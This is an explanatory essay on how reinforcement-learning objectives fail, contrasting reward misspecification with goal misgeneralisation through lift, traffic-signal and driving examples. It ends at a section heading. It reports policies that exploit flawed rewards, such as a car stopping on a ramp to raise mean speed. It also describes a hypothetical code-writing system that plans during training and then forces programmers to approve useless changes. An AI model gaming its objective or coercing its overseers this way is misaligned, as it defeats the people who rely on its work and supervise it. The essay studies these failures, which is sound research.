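# Why objectives that are clear in training can produce unsafe behaviour in deployment

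## How machines are given objectives, and how these fail after training

In machine learning, engineers specify an objective, usually a quantity that a computer can calculate, instead of writing most of the program's behaviour themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the program over many thousands of attempts until it scores well on that objective. Game-playing programs and chatbots both learn much of their behaviour this way.

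A system built this way can score well throughout training and still behave badly in use, sometimes dangerously. One possible reason is that the objective left out something its designers cared about. Another is that the objective was sound, but the system learned a different goal that happened to call for the same behaviour in every training situation. It matters which has happened, because a better-written objective will fix the first problem but may not fix the second.

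### A controller for lifts

A computer that controls a bank of lifts has a purpose that seems clear, which is to make sure nobody waits long. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes (the lit buttons and the positions of the cars) to what the cars do. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, engineers write a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour. Training then searches for a policy that maximises the sum of those numbers. For a lift, the numbers are mostly penalties, such as a set number of points deducted for each second that somebody waits.

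Crites and Barto (1995), in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a controller for a simulated ten-storey building with four cars, during the afternoon rush down to the lobby. As a car approached a floor, it could stop or go past. A small neural network estimated the total cost that would follow each action. When the car next had to decide, the training procedure added the cost built up since the previous decision to the network's estimate of the cost still to come, and adjusted the network to bring its earlier estimate closer to that sum. Early in training the cars chose largely at random, and later they mostly took the action with the lower estimated cost. Training took 60,000 hours of simulated lift time, or four days on a workstation of the period.

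This kind of training usually takes place in a simulator, since a half-trained policy would strand people. *Deployment* comes afterwards, when the system controls lifts in a real building. By then the policy often no longer changes, so it doesn't learn from bad results. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the situations met in training and those met in deployment. For example, if engineers train the system only on an office's morning traffic, there is a distribution shift every afternoon.

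The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to achieve, even if they have not fully written it down. The *written objective* is the reward, penalty or rule that the system is given.

### Which number to minimise

"Short waits" can mean several things. Crites and Barto listed four measures: the average wait, the average of wait and ride together (which they call system time), the share of passengers who wait longer than some limit, usually 60 seconds, and the sum of the squared waits. They chose the last, reasoning that it keeps waits low and also encourages "fair service".

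An example with 100 passengers and two policies shows how squaring relates to fairness. Under policy A, everyone waits 30 seconds. Under policy B, 90 people wait 15 seconds and the other 10, perhaps on a remote top floor, wait 150 seconds.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean wait | 30 s | 28.5 s | B |
| Mean squared wait | 900 | 2,452.5 | A |
| Waits over 60 s | none | 10% | A |

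A 150-second wait is ten times as long as a 15-second one, but its square is a hundred times as large, so a few very long waits outweigh a small saving for many people. Policy A also does better under the 60-second limit, but once someone has waited 61 seconds, they add nothing more to the count however long the car takes.

After choosing a measure, the designer must still write a reward function that adds up to it, because the reward arrives bit by bit. Suppose the controller loses one point per second for each waiting passenger. Over a wait of *W* seconds, the loss adds up to *W*. If the loss each second equals the time the passenger has waited so far, the total is *W*²/2. If it equals the square of that time, the total is *W*³/3. Crites and Barto give an example in which the penalty at each moment is the sum of the squared waits of everyone still waiting. Leaving aside the lower weight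 they put on later penalties, this adds up to something closer to the cubes of the waits than to the squares they set out to minimise. This mismatch, if it is a mistake, favours fairness because it gives long waits more weight.

In *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning*, Wan, Lee and Shin (2024) trained a controller with each of these three running costs for a simulated 20-floor building with four elevator cars. The average waits were almost the same, at 22.0, 22.0 and 22.3 seconds, so an engineer who looked only at the average would see no reason to prefer any of them. The longest waits differed more, at 248, 222 and 203 seconds, though they varied considerably between test runs. Wan and colleagues chose the middle version as a compromise between a low average and fair treatment.

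None of the four measures includes a term for doors that close on a passenger, an overloaded car or a fire. This need not matter if another part of the machine handles what they leave out. Crites and Barto handled some of it with fixed rules: a car could not pass a floor where a rider wanted to get out, and it could not turn round until it had served every rider going its way. These rules matter because a passenger's wait ends on boarding, so squared waits do not directly penalise long rides. Without the rules, a controller might improve its score by picking people up promptly and letting them out late.

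A more recent design has a longer reward function with the same sort of gap. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, modelled the six lifts of a university building in Amsterdam. Their controller loses 0.01 points every tenth of a second for each passenger waiting or riding, and the same for each moving car, to save energy. It gains 2 points when someone boards and 2 more when someone arrives. It also loses 10 points when a full car stops for a call it cannot take, a penalty that discourages wasted stops and has little to do with safety. No part of the reward function concerns fire. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet write that a real installation would need separate strategies for emergencies and for lifts out of service, possibly as ordinary rules alongside the learned controller.

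### When the traffic changes

Distribution shift does not always harm performance. Crites and Barto trained an elevator controller on downward traffic alone, then added passengers going up from the lobby, two a minute on average. It still had the lowest average wait of the controllers they compared, 16.9 seconds, helped by a rule that forced upward-moving cars to stop for every upward call. However, about 1.4% of its passengers waited more than a minute, against 0.5% for a conventional controller that searched through possible assignments of cars. With twice as much upward traffic, the learned controller did better on both measures.

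In the Amsterdam simulation, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet's controller also still outperformed a standard rule-based method when passenger groups grew to 1.5 times and then twice the size used in training.

Wan and colleagues trained four controllers, one each for the morning, lunchtime, evening and in-between traffic of an office, and switched between them by the clock. On three standard traffic profiles that the four had not been trained on, average waits were 198, 82 and 33 seconds, compared with 171, 71 and 26 seconds for a single controller trained on the whole day. Broader training alone does not explain the gap, because a basic version of the all-day controller did slightly worse than the four specialists even on the ordinary day. It outperformed them on that day after Wan and colleagues changed how training reconciled different hours, and adding information on passenger arrival rates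 then increased its lead.

In all these tests the lifts still did roughly the right thing, though how well they did it varied. In the more worrying failures, a system does the wrong thing.

### Three ways for the same lift to go wrong

The three cases that follow are hypothetical. They use one lift controller and change only what goes wrong with it.

Suppose first that the engineers write the mean wait as the objective. Training finds policy B, and on busy days the cars leave the top floor until last. This is *misspecification*, in which the written objective differs from the intended one, so a policy can score well and still behave badly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain that an objective covering only one aspect of the world implies indifference to the rest, so a system will accept a large loss elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Their example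 is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is on the shortest path. Misspecification does not require a distribution shift. The ten stranded passengers already appear in the simulator, and anyone who checks individual waits can see them.

Suppose the engineers write a good objective, covering squared waits and whatever else passengers need, but train the controller only on mornings. Nearly everybody boards at the lobby then, so sending an empty car back there is nearly always right. Returning to the lobby is a *proxy*, a quantity that tracks the intended objective in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. In the evening, the cars still move smoothly and with good timing, but after letting riders out at the lobby, each one waits there with its doors open while people on the ninth floor press buttons for a lift. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of the wrong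 goal in new situations even though the written objective was correct in training. The evening rush is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the proxy gives clearly worse results than the intended objective.

Calling the lobby the controller's *learned goal* means only that the lobby is the goal that best describes what the controller does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation without requiring the system to have a "desire" or an internal representation of a goal.

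In the last case, the controller cannot handle the evening traffic. Two lifts go to the same call, a third shuttles between floors where nobody is waiting, and no goal explains their movements. This is a *capability failure*, a loss of skill in new situations. A controller can also be incompetent from the start. One design that Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet tried made a separate yes-or-no decision for each lift. It sometimes sent no lift to a call, despite a penalty of 100 points each time, because the separate parts could not coordinate well enough.

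Researchers tend to think a system that competently pursues a wrong goal is more dangerous than one that loses its skill. Shah and colleagues saw both failures in a game-playing agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent got stuck and scored about zero when they turned its view upside down. When they swapped in a partner that went round in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner from one penalty to the next and ended far below zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system skilfully pursuing a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while one that has lost its skill risks only accidents. That seems right for software in a game, but accidents are a serious risk in machines that carry people. A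 lift that pursues a wrong goal by idling in the lobby is safer than one that has lost its skill and moves erratically.

### A question that separates them

These failures can mostly be told apart by whether the bad behaviour scores well on the written objective. If it does, the objective is at fault. If it scores badly but is still competent, the learned goal is at fault. If it scores badly and is not competent at anything, the system has lost its skill.

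Policy B passes the mean-wait test with 28.5 seconds, so the engineers should change the measure to fix it. For the lobby habit, which does very badly on squared waits in the evening, changing the measure would be wasted effort. Adding evening traffic to the training data is more promising.

A system's competence needs to be tested separately from its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of training methods for game-like environments, reports scores on the suspected proxy, which played no part in training, and in situations where the proxy and the intended objective agree. For the lift, an engineer would replay a morning to see whether the controller still copes, and measure how reliably its empty cars reach the lobby in the evening. High scores on both, together with long waits upstairs, point to a wrong goal.

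### Where the terms come from

The distinction is older than its current names. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong, and separated a wrong formal objective from a correct one that still led to harm through poor training data or a model too limited for the task. Between these they placed objectives that are correct but impractical to check often. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced "outer alignment" for the match between the programmers' intention and the training objective, and "inner alignment" for the match between that objective and the one a trained system pursues. They considered only systems that search through possible plans and pick the best by some internal standard. In their example maze, every door in training is red, so "reach a door"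 and "reach something red" earn identical rewards until a blue door appears. Langosco and colleagues first called the resulting failure "objective robustness failure", then adopted "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues, whose 2022 definition doesn't require internal search. The distinction has since entered official documents, including *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which uses the terms "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". In continuing formal work, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) again makes retained capability part of the definition.

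### Where the question is hard to answer

We can tell that a policy scores badly only if we know what a good score would be. Crites and Barto could only compare their controller with other controllers, because nobody knew the best possible policy for their building. Raw scores also can't be compared directly across situations. In the simulations of Wan and colleagues, the specialist controllers averaged waits of 81 seconds in the morning rush and 22 seconds in the evening rush, so an average wait of a minute would be very good in the morning and very bad in the evening. A better measure is *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy in the same situation. For most practical problems, regret can only be estimated.

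It can also be hard to tell a wrong goal from no goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can credit any object with an objective if the objective is trivial enough. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. By the same reasoning, the erratic lift succeeds at moving erratically. Shah and colleagues guard against this in their own examples by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system does nearly as well as possible. That is reasonable, but someone still has to judge which tasks are trivial.

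The difficulty is worst when people supply the reward. A formula for squared waits can score any evening, including evenings that never came up in training, but human judges score only what they see. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Perhaps the raters saw few such requests, and the model learned to be informative whatever the request. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might well have rewarded that answer, in which case the fault lay in the objective. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

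*Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes an invented case. A system writes changes to computer code and earns a reward when a programmer approves one. Throughout training, the programmers judge correctly. In deployment, the system forces people to approve useless changes all day. This behaviour scores badly if the written objective was "a useful change, as judged by a programmer", but very well if it was "a programmer presses the approve button". Nothing in training shows which objective was the written one. More than ten full-time researchers took the quiz, and most called the case a failure of outer alignment. When the story added that the system had been planning this during training, almost all of them called it a failure of inner alignment, although the added detail is compatible with the shorter version.

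A reader of the post objected that the hypothetical reward is irrelevant, since a reward that nobody gave cannot have shaped the system. This suggests checking instead whether the system was ever rewarded in training for doing something its designers did not want. Another reader defended the distinction on those terms. This test works well for the lifts. The simulator rewarded policy B for leaving people on the top floor, but it never rewarded an empty car for ignoring a call upstairs. The test works less well where the designers also care about the reasons behind an action. If a system that is biding its time writes useful code, the code looks like a good result to reward, and whether rewarding it was a mistake depends on what the designers meant by good feedback.

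Some failures result from both the rewards used in training and the way the system generalised from them. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, another post by an alignment researcher, proposes sorting these failures by whichever cause contributed most. *Pop quiz* replies that there is often no single root cause. For example, a lift trained only in the mornings to minimise the mean wait could neglect the top floor at nine in the morning and sit in the lobby at five in the evening. An engineer who corrected the measure would still have to fix the lift's behaviour in the evening.

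## What the written objectives of traffic signals and cars leave out

An engineer can look for misspecification without training anything. Because a reward function is a formula, the engineer can calculate the scores of two outcomes and check that the better one scores higher. Traffic signals and self-driving cars suit this kind of audit because researchers have published many reward functions for both, and most people have a view on what a fair junction or a safe drive looks like.

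### One car on a side street

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers for 16 simulated junctions. Every five seconds, each controller either keeps its current green light or changes it, and then receives the reward

*r*(*t*) = *W*(*t*) − *W*(*t*+1).

*W*(*t*) is the total time that the cars now on the roads leading into the junction have waited since entering those roads. A car counts as waiting only while its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. So the controller loses a point for each second that each car waits. When a car leaves the road it was waiting on, its whole wait drops out of *W*, and the controller gains a point for each second of that wait.

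The controller loses 90 points while a car waits 90 seconds and regains them when the car leaves, for a total of zero. Waiting lowers the total only because of discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the total is *W*(0) − (1 − γ)[*W*(1) + γ*W*(2) + γ²*W*(3) + …]. In effect, the controller receives a small penalty at every step for all the waiting built up so far.

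Suppose one car has waited 90 seconds on a side street, 20 cars have each waited 5 seconds on the main road, and the controller can give only one road a green light.

| Measure | Side street | Main road | Larger claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queue length | 1 | 20 | Main road |
| Cumulative wait | 90 | 100 | Main road, narrowly |
| Sum of squared waits | 8,100 | 500 | Side street |

The last row is the measure that Crites and Barto chose for lifts. Under queue length, the lone car counts as one however long it has waited, and discounting can make this much worse. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) used a discount of 0.8 per decision. At that rate, leaving one car at a red light for ever adds a total penalty of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. If changing the lights would leave 20 cars queuing at the next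 decision, that alone adds a penalty of 20. So on a steadily busy main road, the best-scoring policy keeps the side street on red until several more cars have joined the queue there.

Cumulative wait treats the side street better. The lone car's total rises every second, while main-road cars that arrive on green add nothing, so the side street's total eventually becomes larger. But this depends on when counting starts. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, found that some studies count a car's wait from when it entered the road network and others from when it last moved. Under the second definition, a 90-second wait resets to zero if the car rolls forward half a metre.

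Both measures can miss creeping cars. A car moving at 0.2 metres per second, twice the waiting threshold of 0.1, takes twelve and a half minutes to cover one of the 150-metre roads in Alegre and colleagues' simulation, but under their definition it is never waiting.

There is still a good argument for using queue length. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, point out that if seven cars are waiting at a given second, that second adds seven seconds of waiting. Over a period of τ seconds with an average queue of *q*, the waiting adds up to τ*q*. Sharing this among *N* cars, and adding the time that each would need on an empty road of length *l* at free speed μ, gives the average travel time:

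*T* = τ*q*/*N* + *l*/μ.

A shorter average queue therefore means a shorter average journey. The proof assumes no discounting and that a car is either standing still or moving at full speed, which is not true of creeping traffic. It also concerns only the average. In the example, the average wait of nine seconds for the 21 cars hides a long wait, as the average did for the lifts.

### Mixtures of measures

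Most people want traffic signals to shorten journeys, but researchers rarely reward short travel times directly. Wei and colleagues explain that a car's travel time is known only when its trip ends, after several junctions have each acted many times, and that it also depends on things signals do not control. Researchers instead reward quantities they can measure after each action, such as queue length, waiting time, speed, number of stops and frequency of signal changes, usually combined in a weighted sum. Wei and colleagues warn that maximising this sum is not guaranteed to minimise travel time. Small changes to the weights can also change the results dramatically, and there is no principled way to choose them.

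Cabrejas Egea and colleagues compared single measures as reward functions under the same conditions. They simulated a real junction in Greater Manchester, using three and a half months of sensor data to match its traffic, and trained ten controllers with each reward function. They then measured how long the average car was stopped under the best controller from each group.

| What the reward measures | Light traffic | Near capacity | Over capacity |
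| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 s | 8.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Queue length | 6.6 s | 9.0 s | 16.2 s |
| Time spent stopped | 6.6 s | 11.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Change in time spent stopped | 7.2 s | 16.6 s | 29.2 s |
| Cars through the junction | 28.0 s | 51.2 s | 55.7 s |
| Conventional controller, no learning | 8.7 s | 14.8 s | 27.9 s |

Rewarding speed gave the shortest waits at every traffic level, though its lead over rewarding queue length was smaller than the variation between test runs. Surprisingly, controllers trained on stopped time (third and fourth rows) ended up with more of it than controllers trained on speed. The reward in the fourth row has the same form as Alegre and colleagues' reward, and controllers trained on it did slightly worse than the conventional controller in heavy traffic. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that a speed reward penalises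 slow-moving congestion, which stopped time misses. They also think that a snapshot of current speeds suits the learning method better than a total that carries over from earlier steps. They tested only one learning method, so the ranking of rewards might differ with another.

However, speed, like queue length, doesn't reflect how long each driver waits. Releasing the main road gets 20 of the 21 cars moving, and the lone driver's 90-second wait is not counted.

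### People on foot

That comparison left out pedestrians. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) added them to the same junction and tested 30 reward functions. The controller's only information about pedestrians is whether someone has pressed the button, so a queue rule that relied on it would count a crowd of thirty as 1 against the 20 cars. The study's waiting-time formulas do add up each pedestrian's wait, but the controller has to act without a count of them.

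One of the 30 rewards penalised delay to cars and waiting by pedestrians, with equal weights. In normal traffic, it gave cars the shortest average wait of any reward, 6.4 seconds, but pedestrians waited about 850 seconds in runs that lasted only 1,800 seconds. The pedestrian wait was the same at all three traffic levels, presumably because the crossing almost never turned green. When Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton gave pedestrians 95% of the weight, their wait fell to 26 seconds and cars waited only a second and a half longer.

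Giving pedestrians more weight had the opposite effect with a different reward, which counted the people and vehicles that got through the junction. As the pedestrians' share of the weight rose from 50% to 80% and then 95%, their average wait in normal traffic rose from 24 seconds to 52 and then 101. An engineer who read only the formula would probably have expected the wait to fall. The speed-based rewards needed no such tuning. With one of them, cars waited 7.6 seconds and pedestrians 16.

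### Rewards for self-driving cars

In the most thorough audit of this kind, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They studied ten of these closely, writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers, and devised eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

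| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Does it reward a manner of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers do |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 score a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Have trained policies found loopholes? | One mild case |
| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
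| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; a crash penalty plus repair costs is an example |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 papers |

The 13 papers in the first row reward behaviours such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. One penalises having the turn signal on. These are proxies that can easily conflict with good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Designers add such terms, a practice called *reward shaping*, because most of the value of a drive comes at its end, and a system learns slowly from such late feedback. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, but none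 discussed such a guarantee.

Genuine goals can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use, for example, might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel penalty is tiny compared with the penalty for a crash, so the car would still accelerate. Staying in the middle of the lane, by contrast, has no correct weight, because nobody wants it for its own sake.

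For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre trip, the crashing car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for picking up speed, and it loses 2 for ending up outside its lane. The wreck itself barely registers, and the total is 501. The parked car gets zero. (One of the seven papers that fail this check is about a racing game, where road safety is beside the point.)

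### The indifference point

Two papers put the crash below the parked car, as they should. To test these, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash each reward function would accept in exchange for successful trips. Let *G* be the total reward for a trip and *p* the share of trips that succeed. The *indifference point* is the value of *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

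*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

One of the two papers is about crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing takes four seconds, which gives a score of 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and a car that sits still until the 20-second limit scores −1. So

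−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835.

That is about five successful crossings for each crash. To turn this into a distance, they count the successful trips per crash, add half a trip for the crash itself, and multiply by the length of the route, here about 20 metres:

(*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × 0.02 km ≈ 0.11 km per collision.

Under this reward function, a car that hit something every 120 metres would outscore a stationary one. The other paper's reward function was the most cautious of the nine, and under it a car would have to drive more than 1.02 km per collision to outscore a stationary one.

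For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans drive between collisions that the police record. Even a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 travels roughly 2,000 km per collision, crashing about 2,000 times less often than the more cautious reward function would tolerate. A sober driver of the same age travels about 37 times further between collisions. These figures are rough and depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would close the gap.

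Such lenient penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained car crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is as large as it should be, the car may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but think it confuses what the car should achieve with what helps it learn. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or beginning with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. That seems right to me in principle, though they had not shown that training would succeed this way and listed it as future work.

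Even a careful designer can get an attribute wrong. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding progress as the fraction of the route completed. Under that rule, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. Knox and colleagues also suggest valuing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation already puts a value on a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

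### Tuning by trial and error

Designers produced most of these reward functions by choosing weights, training a policy, watching it, adjusting the weights and repeating. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined how this process affects the resulting reward function. Of the 24 experts surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

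Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends fed. The designer writes a reward function by setting four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers tested thousands of these functions under different learning methods and settings. They found that the functions' rankings were largely uncorrelated from one setup to another, so a function that worked well with one learning method could do badly with another.

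They then asked 30 experts to train the best creature they could. Of these, 68% wrote a reward function that was overfitted, meaning that it suited their own choice of learning method or settings but worked less well with others. More seriously, 53% wrote one whose best policy did not perform the task they had in mind. The experts tended to grade each situation by how good it looked, but the learning method adds the grades up. Being hungry but not thirsty might seem to deserve partial credit, as a step towards eating. If the credit is generous enough, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink for all 200 steps.

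Language models now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model writes several reward functions as code, a training procedure produces a policy from each, and the model revises the most successful function. Eight initial reward functions for getting a robot to press a button all passed a check for coding errors, but the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Automation speeds up the search for a high score, but someone still has to choose what the score measures. One policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's reward while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the robots. Their judgements of whether the task was done correlated strongly with the benchmark for simple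 manipulation (0.78) but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36), where excessive force is hard to see on video.

### Measuring agreement with people

Knox and colleagues compare a single pair of outcomes, a crash and a parked car. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to a whole ranking. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a person's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a reward function's ranking, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

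A simplified version of the coefficient takes the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, subtracts the number they rank the opposite way, and divides by the total number of pairs. A person would rank a successful drive first, staying parked second and a crash last. The CARLA reward function ranks two of the three pairs the same way and one the opposite way, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The junction-crossing reward function ranks all three the same way and scores 1, even though it tolerates a crash every 110 metres. The score can only reflect this if the person also ranks gambles, for example by comparing nine safe trips and one crash with staying parked. The published coefficient allows this because it compares distributions of behaviour as well as single trips.

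The coefficient is only as reliable as the rankings people supply, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that inaccurate rankings could mislead the designer. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), moves from tuning rewards by hand with the coefficient to learning them with it. This makes the choice of examples matter more, because a situation that nobody ranked has no effect on the result.

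### From a flaw to bad behaviour

An audit can show that a reward function would score a bad outcome above a good one, but not that a trained policy will find the bad outcome. Knox and colleagues say that one wrongly ranked pair reveals a flaw without showing how severe it is, and they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had noticed any such behaviour during tuning and adjusted the weights until it stopped. A milder case was a racing car that kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line.

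Other parts of a system can also prevent a flaw in the objective from affecting behaviour. The queue-length rule might leave a side street on red indefinitely, but Alegre and colleagues' simulation limits every green light to 50 seconds, whatever the reward.

Sometimes the published formula is not the one the machine was trained on. As printed, one of Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton's speed-based rewards adds points for pedestrians' waiting time, up to a limit. An auditor would conclude that the controller is rewarded for making pedestrians wait. But pedestrians in the simulation waited 16 seconds, among the shortest waits in the study, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

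Bad behaviour in a trained car doesn't prove that its reward is bad, either. As with the lifts, researchers need to check how the policy scores on its own reward function, and only three of the eight closely studied papers that used reward shaping reported that score. Researchers have to train a policy and observe it to learn whether it will exploit a flaw in its reward, as they have done with simulated cars merging on to a highway.

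## Experiments in which the objective was flawed

Researchers can test whether a flaw in a reward function changes behaviour by deliberately introducing one. They train a policy on the flawed reward, then score it on a second reward function that represents the intended objective and is not used in training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with nine flawed rewards in four simulations.

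In the traffic simulation, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulation, which is based on data from Austin, Texas, the policy receives each day's test results but not the true number of infections, and moves social-distancing rules up or down a five-stage scale. The insulin policy chooses a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last policy plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

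Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three types. In a *misweighting*, the reward covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* flaw, it uses the wrong concept, such as speed in place of travel time. In a flaw of *scope*, it measures the right thing over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

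| Simulation | Flaw in the written objective | Type | Effect in larger networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No harm |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Sudden harm |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commute time | Concept | Sudden harm |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Sudden harm |
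| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No harm |
| Epidemic | No penalty for political cost | Concept | Sudden harm |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Harm, but not sudden |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No harm |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Concept | No harm |

For each flaw, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. "Harm" in the table means that larger networks scored lower on the intended objective. "Sudden" means that the score dropped sharply at a certain size, usually with a visible change in behaviour. Five of the nine flaws caused harm, and in four of those five the harm was sudden.

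Only one of the four wrong weightings did harm, compared with three of the four wrong concepts. This makes some sense, because a penalty that is too small still discourages the unwanted behaviour somewhat, while a missing one has no effect. But nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### The car on the ramp

In one of the traffic simulations, cars on a ramp have to merge on to a busy highway. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the terms of both reward functions. The intended one combines commute time, acceleration and the gap between cars, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The flawed one is the same except that mean speed replaces commute time. Most people would probably accept the substitution, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

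Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

When the objective is mean speed, a car can score better by stopping than by merging, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more is about to join them. If it merges, all 21 slow to 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 keep their speed and the mean over all 21 cars is 600/21, or about 28.6 metres per second.

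| | Car merges | Car stops on the ramp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean speed | 27 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Journey of each highway car | 37 s | 33 s |
| Journey of the ramp car | 37 s | Never ends |
| Mean journey, counting ten minutes on the ramp | 37 s | 60 s |

More generally, suppose *N* cars are driving at speed *v*, and a merging car would slow everyone by *d*. Stopping gives the higher mean speed when

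*N* × *v*/(*N* + 1) > *v* − *d*, which means *d* > *v*/(*N* + 1).

With 20 cars on the highway, a slowdown of about 5% makes stopping the better choice, and on a busier highway a smaller slowdown is enough. The stopped car's speed cannot fall below zero, so it can never lower the mean speed by more than *v*/(*N* + 1), however long it stands there, but its commute time can grow without limit.

The change from merging to stopping was probably sudden because there is no good strategy in between. A car that joins the highway slowly would hold up traffic more than one that merges briskly, so a policy cannot get from one strategy to the other by small improvements. The policy that Pan and colleagues picked as an example of acceptable merging had a single hidden layer of four units. An engineer who tested networks of that size and extrapolated the trend would have had no warning of the change. Krakovna,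 Uesato and colleagues had already argued in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a very good learning algorithm might exploit a slight flaw that a poorer one would never find.

A policy can also become more capable without a larger network. When Pan and colleagues gave the self-driving cars finer control over their acceleration, the score on the written objective stayed about the same, but the score on the intended objective fell. More testing in the epidemic, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but slight effect.

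### Why rewarding speed worked at traffic lights

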